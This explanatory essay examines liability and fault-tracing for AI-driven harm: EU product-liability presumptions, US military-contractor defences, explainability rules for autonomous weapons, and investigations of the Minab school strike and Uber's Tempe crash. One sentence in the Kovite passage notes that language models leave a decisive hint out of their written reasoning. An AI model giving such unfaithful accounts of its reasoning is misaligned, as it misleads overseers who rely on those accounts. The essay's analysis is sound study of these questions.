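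The officer's conduct would not necessarily defeat this inference, because the lowered threshold was only one of the causes of the driver's death. The family would have more trouble showing that the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, because even a well-made classifier sometimes mistakes a tractor for a gun, whereas a blender without a defect doesn't shatter. A court could readily infer a defect if the munition had attacked its own launcher. To support that inference from one wrong classification, the family would need error rates from many images, and with those rates it would have little need for section 3.

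### The European presumptions

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

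Claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. In some circumstances it must also presume part of the claimant's case, although the defendant can rebut the presumption:

| What happens or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How this might apply to the tractor |
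|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The maker withholds its test results |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Difficult, because few civilian safety rules cover weapons |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | The maker replies that an occasional wrong classification is not an obvious malfunction |
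| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A munition that mistakes tractors for guns has destroyed a tractor |
| Proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The family can't explain the network, but error rates point to a defect |

The last of these presumptions can apply when a claimant could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system, which the directive's preamble gives as an example of excessive difficulty. The preamble adds that claimants need not explain the system's characteristics to show that they face such a difficulty. European lawmakers therefore expected some claimants to have no explanation, and allowed them to win without one.

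The directive doesn't exclude weapons, unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems that their makers or users intend exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A maker that sells a munition to an EU member's army could therefore face a claim. If the strike happened outside the Union, though, a court would have to decide which country's law applies. The driver's family could claim for his death but probably not for the tractor, because the directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. The disclosure duty falls on the parties to the case, but the army holds the settings log, not the manufacturer. If the family proves a defect, however, the officer's change does not reduce what the maker owes them, because a third party's contribution to the damage is no defence under the directive.

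Presumptions of this kind do not satisfy everyone. *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) examines the draft of this directive and a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission later withdrew. Grozdanovski argues that their evidence rules mainly help courts judge whether defendants complied with regulatory standards, and that claimants also need post-hoc explanations of how the system worked and why it produced the harmful output. Grozdanovski contends that the right to a fair trial requires that claimants can take an effective part in the case, and that they cannot do so without these explanations.

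A presumption may help a family seeking compensation more than an explanation would, because they no longer have to prove the part of the case that is hardest for them to prove. Grozdanovski's objection is more persuasive at the next stage, when the maker tries to rebut the presumption. The maker might produce a heat map that is bright over the tractor's exhaust pipe and argue that any classifier would have made the same mistake. The family must then be able to challenge that account, which would require running their own tests. A maker that built the network carefully can also be at a disadvantage if it can't explain one bad result.

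### Two American barriers

In the United States, the claim might fail before a court considered whether the network was defective. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia in 1983. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

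- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A learned weapon does not easily meet the first condition. If the army specified only that the munition should recognise nine guns out of ten, it never approved the choice of training photographs, and the maker could have trouble claiming that the government had approved the disputed design. The last condition depends on what the maker knew. If the maker had a heat map on file before the sale that was bright over the ploughed earth, and did not tell the army, it could lose the defence. The Court included this condition so that contractors would have no incentive to keep quiet about risks. But because it covers only known dangers, a maker that never examined its network would have nothing to disclose.

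The other barrier comes from *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a case about a mistaken target. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court in California dismissed both sets of claims. The United States has not consented to be sued over its forces' combatant activities in time of war, and the court applied this rule even though Congress had not declared war. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even when they turn out to be civilians, and that imposing such a duty on the manufacturers would make no sense.

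If a court applied *Koohi* to the tractor case, even a perfect explanation of the network would make no difference, because the court would never reach the question of a defect. The family could reply that nobody had authorised the lower threshold, but the mission was authorised. Judges have since disagreed about how far contractors can rely on this protection when they ignore the military's instructions, and the Supreme Court took up that question in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A claim against the government itself would face a further obstacle, because the statute that permits negligence claims against the United States excludes those that arise in a foreign country.

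### Laws that would require an explanation

Courts have never been able to inspect the workings of a soldier's brain. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, argues that we overestimate how well people can explain their own choices. In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the word pairs. She also recounts a 2011 strike in Afghanistan in which American soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men building a fighting position, one with a weapon on his back. Kovite suggests that explainable AI might be more transparent than human judgement and so easier to correct.

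Her comparison is good evidence that fault doesn't require a full account of a decision, since courts judge soldiers without one. It gives less support to her hope for explainable AI, which she made conditional on the Pentagon's research programme succeeding. Language models that leave a decisive hint out of their written reasoning do much the same as the students who praised the Tide box. The psychologists found the influence of the word pairs by comparing people who had seen them with people who hadn't, just as the investigator compared tractors on ploughed earth with tractors elsewhere. Soldiers still differ from networks because a court can question them about what they saw and knew, and punish them if they broke the law, so their explanations matter to guilt in a way that a network's do not.

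Lawmakers could still make explanation a legal requirement, as the organisation Article 36 proposes. It points to civilian rules that already require some automated systems to be explicable and give people they harm a right to a response. A rule like this for weapons would ban some kinds of system outright and give officials a standard for reviewing new ones. It would also change the tractor case, because a state that fielded a network nobody could explain would be in breach before the munition took off. Deciding what counts as an explanation would be difficult. If a heat map were enough, a maker could comply by supplying one that misdescribed the network.

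Diplomats have considered requiring explainability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep paragraph 39(c) of the UN expert group's July 2026 draft, which it said required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The group adopted a revised text in September. Its chair, presenting the text to a preparatory meeting, described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentions neither explainability nor traceability, and Austria complains of deletions and last-minute changes. It is unclear from his summary whether the revised text kept the two words. An army could perhaps meet the requirement he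 described with reliable error rates for each kind of terrain, without explaining the network.

In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on a two-year mandate that leaves the instrument's legal status open, and the expert group will recommend its form, Anews reported. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

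## How was fault traced in real cases?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Other counts range from at least 156, in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), to 168, a figure from Iranian media cited in Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

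If a neural network had picked the school out of a satellite image, investigators would have faced much the same problem as in the invented tractor case. Many people suspected this had happened. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes earlier reports that US forces used Anthropic's language model Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question how far the military had used AI in Iran.

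### The school in Minab

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said humans had made the mistake. The compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command had maintained for decades, and analysts had missed the signs that part of it was now a school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Better checking might have found the school, but that isn't evidence of what the software did before the strike.

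In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a fuller account. They spoke anonymously, so most of the details rest on their word, but outsiders can check the commercial satellite images. These show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

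Some US analysts noticed these changes, the officials said. Bloomberg had reported in June that one of them recorded the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. The site therefore kept its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That label went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which combines more than 150 data sources, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

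Planners had little time to catch the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff once spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the school. Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one.

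The wrong label is more clearly a cause of the strike than the staff cuts are. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the list, so correcting the label would probably have prevented the strike. The cuts may not have mattered, because reviews by the civilian-protection teams had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this site.

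Maven's part is harder to judge. According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

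Whether Palantir shares the fault may depend on what it told those users. If its training material led them to expect a warning about old data, the lack of one would look like a defect. But if Palantir stated in the manual that Maven did not check the age of its data, relying on it to do so would look like misuse. An investigator could find out by reading the manual and questioning the staff. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that a warning was technically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone had promised users one.

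The March report blamed humans, not AI, while the September account listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Both can be right, because some people left a wrong label in a database and others trusted the software to catch it.

Also in September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon's own report was still secret at the time.

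The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon appears not to have released the findings by late November. The Straits Times also lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI as causes, but it credits a Bloomberg investigation and shares wording with the Los Angeles Times account, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

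The published account of Minab is based on dated satellite images showing that the school was visible for years before the strike, database records of what happened to the analyst's note, and interviews about what staff expected of Maven. None of the articles behind it relies on a heat map or any other explanation of a model's output. Suppose Maven could have listed its reasons for recommending the site, and the first was "Revolutionary Guard facility". That explanation would have correctly described why the software made the recommendation, but it would have been wrong about the building. It would have led an investigator to a label that anyone with access could already read in the database.

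Minab is an easy case for those who argue that investigators can find fault without explaining a network, because the reported error was a database label that a person could have read and corrected. In the tractor case, by contrast, the network produced the label "self-propelled gun" from an image.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a perception system did misclassify a person. A modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from data that the car had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

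| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
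| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels mattered because the software used them to predict where objects would go. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane for a vehicle. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

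Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

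The limits make it possible to estimate when the car could still have stopped. Uber allowed a maximum deceleration $a$ of 7 m/s², which could build up at a maximum rate $j$ of 5 m/s³. Full braking therefore took $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to develop, and from speed $v$ the stopping distance was

$$d = vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a}$$

At 44.6 miles per hour, or 19.9 metres per second, this comes to about 42 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before it hit her. The radar had first detected her 3.4 seconds earlier, so if the software had predicted her path correctly during that time, the car could have stopped.

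Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the crash and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The investigator in the tractor case also reran a recorded event, but changed one factor at a time. Uber's new software differed from the old in several ways, so its test doesn't show which change would have saved her.

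Volvo also ran simulations of the crash using its cars' own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 simulated versions of her movements and reduced the speed of impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Both companies had an interest in the results, since Uber wanted to resume testing and Volvo sells cars with this braking system.

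### The operator and the company

Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she was using the tablet that connected her to the driving software. But records showed that she had not touched the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, and data from streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it.

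The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent about the automation. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

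The evidence against Uber came largely from its own records. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It could watch operators on video but rarely did, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones.

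Uber also expected jaywalkers, although its software did not allow for them. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. A lawyer trying to prove that the danger was foreseeable would find this evidence more useful than a heat map of the sensor data.

The NTSB traced causes rather than fault. It does not assign legal liability, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A court would have to decide for itself whether the operator or Uber had breached a duty, but it would need much the same facts as the NTSB, such as what Uber knew about jaywalkers and why it removed the second operator.

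The inquiry left largely unexplained why the software labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't say what kind of model chose the labels or which features of the scene led to that one. The NTSB says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. That explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label, since the crosswalk rule it describes applied to an object's goal, after the software had chosen a class. An explanation method might have helped explain the label, as might reruns with the bicycle removed from the data. Engineers would want the answer to fix the classifier, but it would not change the findings about phones, staffing and jaywalkers.

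Tempe is a better test than Minab of whether investigators can establish fault without an explanation, but it is still easier than the hardest version of the tractor case. In Tempe, people had written the rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed the brakes, so investigators could learn what those rules were. A human was also supposed to be watching the road. A munition may have no such rules or supervisor between the network's score and the attack. If its settings were also correct and its test results good, investigators would have far fewer places to look for a failure outside the network.

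### If the records had been missing

The video from the front of the Uber car made the road look darker than it was. The woman becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact, so investigators who had only the video might have decided that nobody could have seen her in time. In a police test at the same hour, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

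Without the software's log, the NTSB could still have found that the operator was distracted, but not whether the sensors had missed the woman, the software had misclassified her, or the software had identified her correctly and then failed to brake. Uber also could not have rerun the crash without the sensor data. The case against the company would then have depended much more on how it supervised its staff.

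The NTSB got the log from Uber, the company with the most to lose. Investigators checked the log's speed and movement data against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. But Volvo's recorders didn't record how Uber's software had labelled the woman, so investigators couldn't use them to confirm that part of the log.

The streaming records were just as important to the case against the operator. The camera showed where she was looking, but her phone was below the tablet, out of view. Without the tablet's log and the streaming records, it would have been harder to disprove her claim that she was doing her job.

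In the Minab case, the analyst's note from 2019 shows that the problem was not simply a failure to notice the school. Without the note, investigators might have blamed the analysts for missing the changes and overlooked the gap between the two databases. If nobody had kept a history of the target's label, investigators would have had trouble ruling out the early suspicion that AI had misidentified the building, and they might have had to examine Maven's models. Explanation methods would then have mattered more.

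People outside the US government already lack most of these records. They have the commercial satellite images and the anonymous accounts, but not the database entries or the full interviews. In July, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there", but two months later officials said the Pentagon's report had been almost complete for several months. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iran's Press TV. If any of those cases gets far enough for a court to order disclosure, Iran's lawyers should ask first for the 2019 note and the label's history.
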